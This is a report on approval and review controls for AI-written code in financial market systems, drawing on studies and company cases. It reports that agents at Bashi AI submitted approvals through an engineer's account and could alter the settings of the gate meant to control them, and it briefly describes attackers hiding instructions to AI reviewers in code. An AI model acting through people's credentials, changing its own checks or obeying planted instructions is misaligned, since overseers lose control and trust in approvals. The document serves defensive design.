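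Even if every agent is identified correctly, the approval record shows which agent acted but not whether a person decided anything. An agent can write "approved on the instructions of the technical lead" in its own review, but this is only the agent's account of events.

### Credentials that only people hold

A stronger approach is to give approval rights only to credentials that agents can't use. GitLab can require people to log in again each time they approve, which prevents an agent from using a session that someone left open, but this doesn't help if the agent has the password. Access tokens cause a similar problem, since they work for whoever holds them.

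If the credential is secure, its use is good evidence that a person submitted the approval. It is weaker evidence that the person made a considered decision, because someone can log in and approve whatever an agent recommends. It can't show how closely the person read the code. Manji concluded from one engineer's answers that an approval at Bashi AI meant the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that the engineer had read every line. A firm should define what its own approvals mean.

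### Gate settings that agents cannot change

Agents at Bashi AI could also alter the settings of the gate meant to control them. In a market system, only people should be able to change those settings, using credentials that their agents do not have. The firm should apply the rules to administrators as well, and log every settings change with the person's name and the reason.

The log matters because today's settings don't prove what the settings were last month. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software against tampering, requires evidence that a control was on continuously. After any gap, the firm can claim the control only from a new starting revision. Even continuous enforcement proves only that each merge met the rule. For example, the gate at Bashi AI enforced its rule on all 263 merges, including the 71 for which agents submitted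 the approvals.

### Two-person rules

In version 1.2 of the SLSA framework (SLSA, 2025), the highest level of *Source* also requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. *Source* defines a trusted person as a human. The two can be the person who uploads the change and a reviewer, or two reviewers, and both must agree to the final revision.

If an engineer uploads an agent's fix and takes responsibility for it, one other person has to review it. If the agent uploads the fix by itself, two people have to review it, because the agent doesn't count as a person. Of the 192 merges at Bashi AI with approvals from engineers' accounts, 185 were pull requests that agents had opened through the lead's account. Unless the lead had personally agreed to those changes, at most one person had agreed to each of them.

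SLSA lets firms exempt a "trusted robot" from the rule, such as a bot that copies code between projects or updates outside components. The exemption requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code, so a coding agent that takes instructions from one engineer would probably not qualify.

Two-person rules make it harder for one person to slip in a harmful change, but they don't prove that either person understands the change. Two engineers can approve a settlement calculation without knowing the market convention, or both can rely on the same AI summary. A working draft of SLSA's *Source* includes an optional control in which every part of the code has named experts, and all the relevant experts must approve each change. For the strictest projects, they must approve it again after any edit. This control comes closer to what a market system needs, but each expert also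 has to know which claim they are confirming.

Approval from a different account is also weak evidence that two people were involved. By default, GitLab stops the person who opened a change from approving it, but someone who later added code to it can still approve. GitHub has an optional setting that requires someone other than the author of the latest edit to approve it. Firms should use such settings, because reviewers may otherwise be approving their own work.

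### A model approval record

The US federal rule on electronic signatures for food and drug records is a useful model for finance. It requires a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. An ordinary pull request approval doesn't record which of these meanings the reviewer intended.

An approval record for a market system needs six fields. In this example, a trading expert approves how the broker's fix for early closing times before holidays behaves in the market.

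| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Revision | The full label of the revision under review, and of the combined revision that the firm tested for release |
| Decider | The trading expert's name and role, with the approval submitted through a credential that only this person holds |
| Claim checked | "The algorithm stops trading at the correct time on every early-closing day in next year's calendar" |
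| Evidence seen | The exchange's published calendar, and test results from three past early closes. The expert did not read the code |
| Conditions | Operations must load next year's calendar before release. The release gate blocks the change until a named person confirms this |
| Expiry | 14 days after approval, or immediately if the revision or the exchange's calendar changes |

The claim in an approval record should be specific enough to be proved wrong. Anyone can check a claim that the algorithm's stopping times match the calendar, but an investigator can't test "the change looks good". The engineer who reviews the code would file a separate record with a different claim, such as that the algorithm still works after a restart on an early-closing day. The gate should then require a record for each claim that matters, not just a certain number of approvals.

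In the evidence field, the expert should identify which test results they used and say what they did not examine. One Bashi AI engineer ran a test five times and saw it fail three times, although it had passed in the platform's automated run. An entry of only "Tests passed" would have left out that difference.

The expiry date accounts for changes outside the code. If the exchange announces a new early close a week after the approval, the revision hasn't changed and Manji's test would still pass, but the expert's claim may no longer be true. The 14 days are only an example, and a firm could allow longer for a settlement calculation whose rules rarely change and much less for a fix that depends on current market conditions.

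An agent can fill in the revision labels and attach the test results, which other people can verify. The person making the decision should write the claim, the evidence and any conditions, and submit the record without an agent's help. Manji points out that a record of a decision is not independent evidence if the agent could have written it. Writing these entries might take five minutes, which is reasonable for a change that affects orders or payments but too long for each of hundreds of edits to log messages.

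## Does expert review find the faults?

An approval record can show what an expert checked and concluded, but not how often experts are wrong. The case for making people review every change depends on four premises:

1. People find faults that tests and AI reviewers miss.
2. Reviewers look closely enough to find them.
3. They have enough time.
4. Their objections stop bad changes.

Review stops a faulty change only if all four conditions hold, and modest losses at each point add up. Suppose 100 faulty changes get through the tests. If reviewers have time to study 80 of them and find the fault in half of those, and managers overrule a quarter of the objections, review stops 30 of the 100.

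### What people find

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that broke a written requirement but passed the checks participants had to run. For example, one task was to total a member's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

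People can catch faults that tests miss, but these programmers caught fewer than half of them. Their success rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

In an older experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared reviews by people, by AI and by the two together. Twenty-nine developers reviewed small programs containing 48 planted faults. Most of the faults made the code harder to maintain, but some produced wrong results, such as a conversion to base 16 that used base 8. The developers did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4, a model that is now long out of date.

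Newer work tests AI reviewers alone. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) used open-source pull requests with known defects, and *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) used benchmark programs with planted bugs.

| Study | Reviewer | Share of faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Developers alone | 50% (median) |
| Tufano and colleagues | GPT-4 alone | 42% (average) |
| Tufano and colleagues | Developers with GPT-4's review | 50% (median) |
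| Dissanayake and colleagues | People working with an agent | 39% (fixed) |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | Best AI reviewers | About a third |
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | AI reviewers | About 99% |

The last two rows probably differ so much because a planted bug in a benchmark program is easier to see than a real defect in a large project. A matching engine is more like the large project.

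High detection rates also come with false alarms. The AI reviewers that caught 99% of the buggy programs wrongly rejected 14% to 16% of the sound ones. If 10 of every 100 changes are faulty, such a reviewer would reject nearly all of those 10 plus about 13 good ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Automated checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The models tested as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 harmless changes. The researchers chose the model that caught the most defects and also rejected the most harmless changes.

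Human reviewers probably add the most when code is wrong only because it breaks a convention of the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports experiments in which Claude found five textbook bugs every time. The researchers then tested faults such as spreading an insurance premium over a fixed 365 days, or interpolating an interest rate linearly where the convention is logarithmic. AI reviewers detected these faults between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the clues in the code.

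An expert who uses the convention every day should do better, although none of these experiments tested experts in trading or settlement. People also comment on a wider range of issues than AI reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. More than 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. People also raised questions of understanding and testing, and asking what the code is for can expose a mistaken requirement.

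### How closely reviewers look

Most participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment checked the agent's work, but many of their checks could not have revealed the fault.

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault in that evidence | 30 |
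| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults without a targeted check. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code was unlikely to expose the missing refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose them, because the balance should be zero.

Participants rarely knew that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. A minimum reading time would not necessarily help, since some of the extra minutes probably went on fixing the fault.

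Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for other evidence, may get worse as agents improve. A good agent produces long runs of correct changes, and its reviewers may have relaxed by the time a bad one arrives. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

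AI comments can also narrow a reviewer's search. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who worked alone commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's review. Another group, given a review that listed every planted fault, usually kept the full list. In effect, developers with AI help found little beyond what the AI pointed out, which explains why the pair in the table did no better than people alone.

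In studies so far, telling reviewers that an AI wrote the code changes their attitude more than their accuracy. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 people, mostly students, to choose between two security patches. AI had written both, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one of them, and some switched to that patch. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of 32 people, reviewers took longer over code labelled as AI-written but gave it about the same scrutiny. Requiring an "AI-written" label may therefore lengthen reviews without helping reviewers find more faults.

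Records from real projects show how often people visibly take part in reviews, but not how well they read the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in popular open-source projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from AI agents, and 16% showed some human involvement. The researchers counted silent approvals as no review, so the share with human involvement is probably higher.

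In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% of those on people's pull requests. Someone can write many such comments without judging whether the change is right. Even the comments that Duma and colleagues classed as human review include "lgtm", short for "looks good to me".

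### Whether reviewers have time

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who use coding agents. Of 202 respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-written code. Of the 201 asked about difficulties, 51% said they found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% struggled with changes that were large or spanned many files. Only 2% generally found such reviews easy. These are opinions from volunteers recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the survey site Prolific, so the percentages may not hold for developers at banks or exchanges.

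Measured review times make the complaint believable. In the 2024 experiment, developers working without AI help took 42 minutes on average to review a program of 75 to 528 lines, and typically missed half of the planted faults. At that pace, four hours of reviewing a day would cover five or six such programs.

One proposed remedy is to have experts approve something shorter than the code, such as assertions, which are lines that state what must be true of the result. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested how well 86 programmers could judge them. Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but wrong ones only 49%, which is about chance. They were equally confident in both cases.

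A wrong assertion can look reasonable. In one example from the study, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set distance. The AI's assertion was meant to stop each number from being compared with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, which are as close together as numbers can be. Plain-language explanations did not help people overall, and poor ones made them less accurate but more confident.

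A firm can also give reviewers more time by limiting how many changes its agents submit, since an exchange does not have to accept code as fast as agents can write it.

Even people who review code carefully may overlook what an agent does while writing it. Wu and colleagues found that, of 105 respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without looking closely. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, which is not significantly different. An agent that changes a production setting may leave no trace in the code for even the most thorough reviewer to find, so firms need to limit these actions through permissions.

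### Whether objections stop bad changes

The best evidence from finance predates coding agents. The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) covers more than a million production changes that financial firms made in 2019. Its main sample was 23 wholesale, retail and insurance firms, so most of the changes were probably not to market systems. Incidents followed 1.6% of all changes and 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 major changes, which usually get the most scrutiny.

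Many firms send major changes to a change advisory board, a group that assesses, authorises and schedules them. These boards approved over 90% of the major changes they saw, and some rejected none all year. The FCA suggested that many boards may work more like "flight control", which keeps changes from colliding, than like a check on quality.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that a board is useless. If 6 of every 100 major changes would cause an incident, a perfect board would reject those 6 and approve 94. A board can also stop changes before it meets. Suppose staff prepare 100 changes but withdraw 20 because they know the board will ask for test results they don't have. If the board then rejects 4 of the remaining 80, it has approved 95%, yet the process has stopped 24 changes.

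The higher incident rate for major changes doesn't show whether expert review finds faults either. Participants in the regulator's workshops attributed the rate to the complexity of major changes and the difficulty of splitting them up, and these changes might have failed even more often without a board to review them.

A board that rejected nothing all year is harder to defend if some of the changes it approved then failed. The board may have improved proposals by asking questions, but the firm would need records of those improvements to show it. The regulator's figures add some doubt about the value of formal approval, because only 1.5% of emergency changes, which went through a shortened process, caused a new incident. However, staff may not have logged a new incident when one was already open for the same problem.

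The FCA found that firms with fewer failures tended to make smaller, more frequent releases and to draw on a wide range of technical and business knowledge. These are correlations, and well-run firms probably do many things better. The FCA also found that firms relied heavily on manual testing and peer review, which it called prone to human error.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that projects adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions on pull requests, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. But a person's objection can still go unaddressed. Bashi AI merged two changes without the fixes that an engineer had made a condition of approval.

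### The case against mandatory review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, concludes that mandatory human review is no longer worth its cost for most changes. The paper presents no new data and relies on earlier studies. Its argument has three steps:

1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce standards, share knowledge and keep each other informed, and agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply.
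2. When agents write the code and people must review it, people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. This gives little real assurance, and the queue grows as agents get faster.
3. Review takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large companies, while the number of defects that only a person would catch keeps shrinking. The cost now exceeds the benefit.

Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is unsure or the change crosses a set risk threshold. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Most changes to a matching engine or a settlement system would be exceptions of this kind, so the proposal is less radical for market systems than its title suggests.

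The experiments support much of the second step, since people do accept plausible code with great confidence. The first step is weaker because it compares human reviewers at their worst in everyday work with AI reviewers on benchmarks. Even the best AI reviewers in *CR-Bench-v2* missed about two-thirds of known defects, and the study concludes that agents should assist human reviewers rather than decide what gets merged.

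The safeguards in the proposal also have gaps. Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to agree, to reduce missed faults. But in the missile-defence experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, programs by different agents failed together far more often than expected by chance. Calling in a person when the agent is unsure works only if the agent can detect gaps in its own knowledge. An AI reviewer that has never encountered a market's interest convention has no basis for flagging a calculation that breaks it. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

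Whether review is worth its cost depends mostly on how much a missed fault would cost. Suppose a review takes $100 of an expert's time, one change in 1,000 has a fault that everything else missed, and the reviewer catches 40% of such faults. If the fault would cost $5m, the review saves $2,000 on average, far more than it costs. If the fault would cost $2,000, the review saves 80 cents. Monperrus is therefore probably right about most edits to log messages but wrong about changes to a risk check, even if the reviewer catches the same share of faults in both.

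In 2026, officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, took the view that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. The evidence partly supports them, because adding a person to a process often does little to improve detection. An accountable executive has a reason to pay for better tests, limit the flow of changes and check whether reviews work, none of which a tired reviewer can do. But making an executive accountable does not by itself reveal faults, and RTS 6 still requires a designated person to review material changes to trading algorithms, so firms should make that review useful.

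### Reviews that find more

In the most useful reviews, the reviewer starts from a requirement and works out what result would prove the code wrong, as in the earlier example of the three $6m orders. If an agent rewrites the code that calculates what each member of a clearing house must pay at the end of the day, an operations expert could write down a case with one trade and a correction that cancels it. The payment should be zero.

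The team can also run the new code on last month's trades and compare the results with what members actually paid, a check that doesn't depend on the code's author understanding the rule. If an agent misread a rule and wrote tests based on the same misreading, the tests would pass but the payments would not match. Past data may not include rare events, though, and an old payment may itself have been wrong, so the team still needs the expert's invented cases and the written rule.

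The reviewer should look for faults before seeing any AI comments, because those comments seem to narrow the person's own search. Tufano and colleagues recommend using an automated review as a further check after the manual one, though they warn that this won't save time. The order matters less for formatting changes that don't need an expert's attention.

A firm can also test its reviewers by occasionally planting a known fault in a change. *CR-Bench-v2* recommends testing AI reviewers against known defects before relying on them, because a reviewer can write useful comments and still miss most defects. 78% of one tool's comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the defects. The same test would work for people and for change advisory boards, whose approval rates show little about how well they find faults.

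Feedback from such tests may also improve reviewers. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of the silent faults at first and 51% in a second round, after seeing their results, though practice may explain some of the gain. One participant said they checked more thoroughly because the first results made them suspect "a trap in the questions". Reviewers should know that the firm plants faults, but not when. The release gate must block every planted fault, even if the reviewer approves it.

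## When a change can be approved without a person reading it

Expert review takes time and often misses faults, so some firms have stopped requiring it for changes that look harmless. They do this in three ways, which differ in where people still use their judgement.

| Arrangement | What happens to a change | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval of a class | It passes because people have already approved all changes of its type | What belongs to the type, and whether the tool that makes such changes is sound |
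| Automatic approval | Software checks it against written rules, then accepts it or sends it to a person | What the rules are, and what to do with changes that fail them |
| Automatic release | Software installs it in production | When releases may happen, and whether to stop or reverse one |

Advance approval suits changes that a tool makes the same way every time. If an exchange wants to rename a variable that appears in 3,000 files, experts can check the renaming script once and approve everything it produces. An agent told to "tidy this code" may edit each file differently, so a person or a program has to examine each edit.

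*CM-3*, a security control from the US standards agency NIST, also starts from types of change. An organisation first decides and documents which types it will control, then reviews each proposed change of those types.

Approval and release can be automated separately. Ona, which sells software for coding agents, lets an AI agent approve low-risk changes, but a person always clicks the merge button (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). The click records a person's name, although that person need not have read the code. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automates more of the process. Its *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the company's pull requests are approved automatically with no human reviewer, and that merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average. The engineer who ships a change is still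 expected to watch it go live.

### How Meta's RADAR works

Meta uses both advance and automatic approval in a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) described the system in May. Over the previous year, the average change had doubled in size and changes per developer had risen 51%, mostly because of AI agents. The share of changes that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

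A change made by software passes through six stages:

1. Source. RADAR identifies what made the change. Some come from fixed scripts, which people have approved in advance as a class. Others come from an AI model or from an agent following a runbook, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.
2. Eligibility. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that needs extra reviews, and code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on controls over financial reporting. A runbook also needs a clean record over the past 60 days, with no production incidents, few reverts (changes that someone later undid), few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes. Daily caps range from 10 to 2,000 changes per runbook.
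3. Risk score. A model trained on past incidents ranks changes by how likely they are to cause one. By default, an AI-made change must rank among the safest 20%. Runbooks with strong safety records get a looser limit, the safest 50%.
4. AI review. A language model reads the code and compares each edit with lists of safe and risky types. It must find only safe ones, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of risk, such as a logic error, sends the change to a person.
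5. Tests. The change must pass automated checks that don't depend on an AI's opinion.
6. Merge. RADAR waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject the change, and then merges it.

Changes from fixed scripts skip the risk score and the AI review. By default, changes written by people must rank among the safest 5% before the author can merge them ahead of a human review. RADAR can waive that later review if the change passes further checks.

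Each part of Meta can set these limits for itself, and one has relaxed the risk-score limit for automated changes so far that it relies on the AI review instead. The waiting period before a merge also provides little protection unless someone reads the change during it, which is unlikely for a runbook that merges 2,000 changes a day.

### What RADAR's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes at Meta and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took over four times as long.

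RADAR selects changes that were less likely to cause incidents anyway, so the low incident rate does not show that it made any change safer. Suppose a company makes 5,000 simple changes and 5,000 complex ones, and one of the simple changes and 50 of the complex ones cause incidents. If software approves all the simple changes and people review all the complex ones, the incident rate for changes approved by software is a fiftieth of the rate for those reviewed by people, even if the software never stops a fault.

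Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned to RADAR at random and that their figures do not measure cause and effect. As more direct evidence, they report that experts at Meta examined the incidents caused by RADAR's changes and judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. This is encouraging, though the experts were judging their own company's system.

Comparing changes of similar risk would be fairer. Vercel, a web-hosting company, came closer to doing this in its largest shared codebase, which includes its sign-up pages and customer dashboards. According to Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an AI model labels each pull request high or low risk, and low-risk ones can merge without a reviewer. Developers later reverted none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed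 anyway.

The two groups did about equally well. At the reviewed group's rate, 671 changes would produce 2.6 reverts on average, with about a 7% chance of none. Even this comparison is imperfect, because engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed and may have chosen the ones that worried them.

Intercom's comparison is much weaker. The company reports that developers reverted 0.53% of backend changes written by AI and 5.39% of those written by people, but it did not match the two groups for difficulty. If engineers give agents the routine work and keep the hard problems, the agents' changes would need fewer reverts regardless of who approved them.

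### Morgan Stanley's earlier system

Morgan Stanley automated part of its approval process before coding agents existed. Paul (2022), an executive director at the bank, described the old process in a conference talk, *Automated Change Management*. One engineer counted 81 steps to get a single line of code into production. A change could need seven or eight approvers, often senior people. Approval took three and a half days on average, and deployment then took half a day.

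The bank had added many of these approvers one at a time after incidents and never removed them. Developers also filled in a form with eight questions about the risk of each change, but they did this so often that they gave the same answers every time.

The new process replaced the form with a score based on data the bank already had. It took account of:

- how critical the system was, and its history of incidents and failed deployments
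- the size of the change and how long it would take to install
- whether the deployment was automated
- whether the change had passed its tests.

The team checked these rules against the bank's past changes and gave more weight to the factors that best predicted incidents. Changes that scored below a threshold were approved automatically, and people still reviewed the rest.

Colleagues still had to approve the requirements and the code, so the bank kept authors separate from approvers. It automated only the later permission to install code that a person had already reviewed. The talk is evidence for removing layers of senior sign-off, but it provides little evidence about merging code that nobody has read.

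In a six-month pilot in 2021, the bank made 1,500 changes to 58 systems through the new process with no change-related incidents. At its usual rate of 1.5%, it would have expected about 22. As with RADAR, the bank had picked low-risk changes, so some of that difference would have appeared anyway. By the time of the talk, about 10% of its software changes used the new process.

Changes to one important compliance system used to take two weeks. During the pilot, someone found a bug in that system at 5:57 p.m., and the fix was running by 6:42 p.m.

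One senior colleague objected that teams could easily game the score. Paul replied that this was the aim, because a team that automated its deployments to get a better score would also make them safer. His argument works for automation but less well for the size of a change, because a team can split one risky change into five small ones that each score well but have the same combined effect.

### How much risk a score leaves behind

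A risk score can sort changes well and still let many harmful ones through. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags the riskiest 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. For illustration, that example can be combined with the 1.6% incident rate that the FCA found at financial firms:

- Of 10,000 changes, 160 cause incidents.
- The score flags 1,000 changes, including 96 of the 160.
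- The other 64 are among the 9,000 unflagged changes, a rate of about 0.7%, or 1 in 140.

If the firm stopped reviewing the unflagged changes, it would do 90% fewer reviews, and those changes would cause incidents at less than half its usual rate. But one incident in every 140 unread changes is still far too many for code that handles orders.

The real figure could be worse. The 1.6% comes from firms where people already approved changes, so dropping those approvals might raise it. The 60% may also be optimistic. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best version of Meta's score caught about 42% of severe faults when it flagged 10% of changes. That would leave 92 incidents among the 9,000, or about 1 in 100. Meta may have improved the score since.

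The same model caught more of the severe faults, about 89%, when it flagged half of all changes. In the example, that leaves 18 incidents among 5,000 unflagged changes, or about 1 in 280. That rate is roughly the limit RADAR sets for its most trusted runbooks, so RADAR also needs the AI review, the tests and the clean record.

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, developed a similar score, but it is intended to flag changes for human review, not to approve or block them on its own. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2,980 changes, of which 149 had caused incidents. It caught 79% of those 149, and 93% of the changes it flagged were risky.

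Their results also suggest how a firm should build such a score. When they simply asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which changes were risky, about 84% of its warnings were false alarms. The number of lines changed was also a poor guide to risk, while the complexity of the code was a much better one. Size limits are still popular because they are easy to apply. Ona's policy, for example, allows automatic approval only below 1,000 changed lines, and it also excludes changes to databases, infrastructure, access rights and monitoring.

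A score built for code may miss other kinds of change. Meta (2025) reported that changes to configuration, the settings that control how software runs, are another large cause of incidents, and that it was developing separate models for them. On a trading system, the maximum order size is often a setting, and raising it can be as dangerous as editing the risk check.

Firms can also use a risk score to add review where it is most needed. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 of its riskiest changes. Some got an extra expert reviewer and a warning that the change's author had to answer before merging. The share of changes that ended up below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by 0.45%. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the RADAR figures,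 but the improvement was in risk scores, which may not translate into fewer incidents.

### How long a clean record has to be

A firm that has made n changes without an incident can estimate how high the true incident rate could still be. If each change has probability p of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

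| Clean changes | 95% upper bound on the incident rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 |
| 1,500 (Morgan Stanley's pilot) | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a firm therefore needs about 30,000 changes without an incident. If it makes 100 eligible changes a week, that takes almost six years. A single incident in that time raises the requirement to about 47,000 changes.

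The assurance RADAR's 60-day rule provides depends heavily on how many changes a runbook merges. A runbook that merges 10 changes a day has at most 600 clean changes after 60 days, which only shows that its incident rate is probably below 1 in 200. At 2,000 changes a day, the same period could show that the rate is probably below 1 in 40,000.

The calculation assumes that every change carries the same risk, that incidents are independent, and that the firm notices each one and traces it to the right change. None of these assumptions holds well in market systems. An agent that misunderstands a rule may repeat the mistake in 50 changes, so those changes amount to only one test of its understanding. A fault in the code for early closing times may stay hidden until the day before a holiday, after the firm has counted the change as clean.

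The calculation also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. A new AI model weakens this assumption because the record covers the old model's mistakes. The new model may be better on average but still make errors the old one never made, and the firm may start giving it harder work. Ona treats a switch to another model as a material change to its approval policy, and a senior executive must sign off on such changes.

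AI companies now release new models every few months. A firm with 100 eligible changes a week might complete 2,000 before it switches models, so it would never reach 30,000 with one model. It can recover some of the evidence by having the new model review old changes whose outcomes are known. But a clean record alone can't justify unread changes to a matching engine. Either a check must prove the change harmless, or the change must be of a type that could do little damage.

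### The case for using it in market systems

Automatic approval can give reviewers more time for high-risk changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that the amount of review should depend on risk, because requiring a person to read every line limits agents' output to what people can review. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers also raised security concerns in 27.2% of their reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%.

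The reviews that a firm gives up may have prevented few problems. Before the experiment, people at Vercel approved over half of all pull requests without a comment. During the experiment, only one change caused an incident, and a person had approved it after the AI labelled it high risk. Intercom also points out that people had approved the code changes behind its past outages, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because people approved every change at that time, including the good ones.

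Security patches are urgent because leaving a known flaw open while its patch waits in a queue is a risk. By mid-November, Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that AI found.

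### The case against

The same rush to patch can be dangerous. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that badly installed patches were linked to outages at several large American banks in November. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". An approver who can't see those systems adds little protection, but removing the approver doesn't supply the missing information.

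Most patches don't need to skip review. According to a security researcher quoted by BNN Bloomberg, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026. A firm can review patches for those 1.4% first and the rest at a normal pace, although it has to allow for attackers who start exploiting other flaws later.

Scores like Meta's predict how likely a change is to cause an incident, not how much harm the incident would do. Most incidents are minor. The FCA's sample implies more than 16,000 change-related incidents in 2019, but firms reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the regulator that year and attributed only 17% of them to changes. For a clearing house, one wrong collateral calculation could do more harm than all the minor incidents combined, and such errors might be too rare for a model to learn from.

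A market operator would also have less data to train a score on. If it makes 2,000 changes a year and 1.6% cause incidents, it gets 32 examples a year. Collecting the 149 that Prime Video had would take nearly five years, and by then AI agents might be writing quite different code.

The companies that have gone furthest in approving changes without human review exclude the code most like that in a market system. Meta leaves out code under financial-reporting controls, and Vercel requires human review for payments, security and data integrity. Vercel's AI labels a change low risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. This rule is reasonable for web pages but unsafe for a settlement calculation, where the code may show no sign that it breaks a market convention.

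An attacker could also hide instructions to the AI reviewer in a change. Vercel removes invisible characters, never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors, and gives its model only two possible answers. It says the worst an attack could do is get one low-risk change approved. But an attacker would be trying to get a dangerous change labelled low risk, and one such change to a matching engine could cause serious losses.

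Financial regulations partly determine which changes can be approved automatically. RTS 6 leaves little room for automatic approval of material changes to algorithmic trading systems. DORA seems to allow it for immaterial changes, if a function independent of the developers controls the approval rules.

Much of the code around a market system can't affect a trade or a payment, and the case for approving changes to it automatically is convincing. The case is weak for code that can affect them, because the savings are small compared with the possible loss and nobody has a long enough record of automatic approval to rely on.

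### Conditions by type of change

In the table, "limit" means that software may approve such changes up to a daily cap, and that people later read a random sample of them.

| Type of change | Automatic approval | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, formatting, and renaming by a fixed script | Allow as a class | Experts have checked the script, and the compiled program is identical before and after |
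| Log messages | Allow | No alarm or other program reads them, and the code is not on a time-critical path |
| New tests | Limit | The agent can't edit or remove existing tests |
| Internal tools and reports | Limit | They can't send orders, move money or feed official reports |
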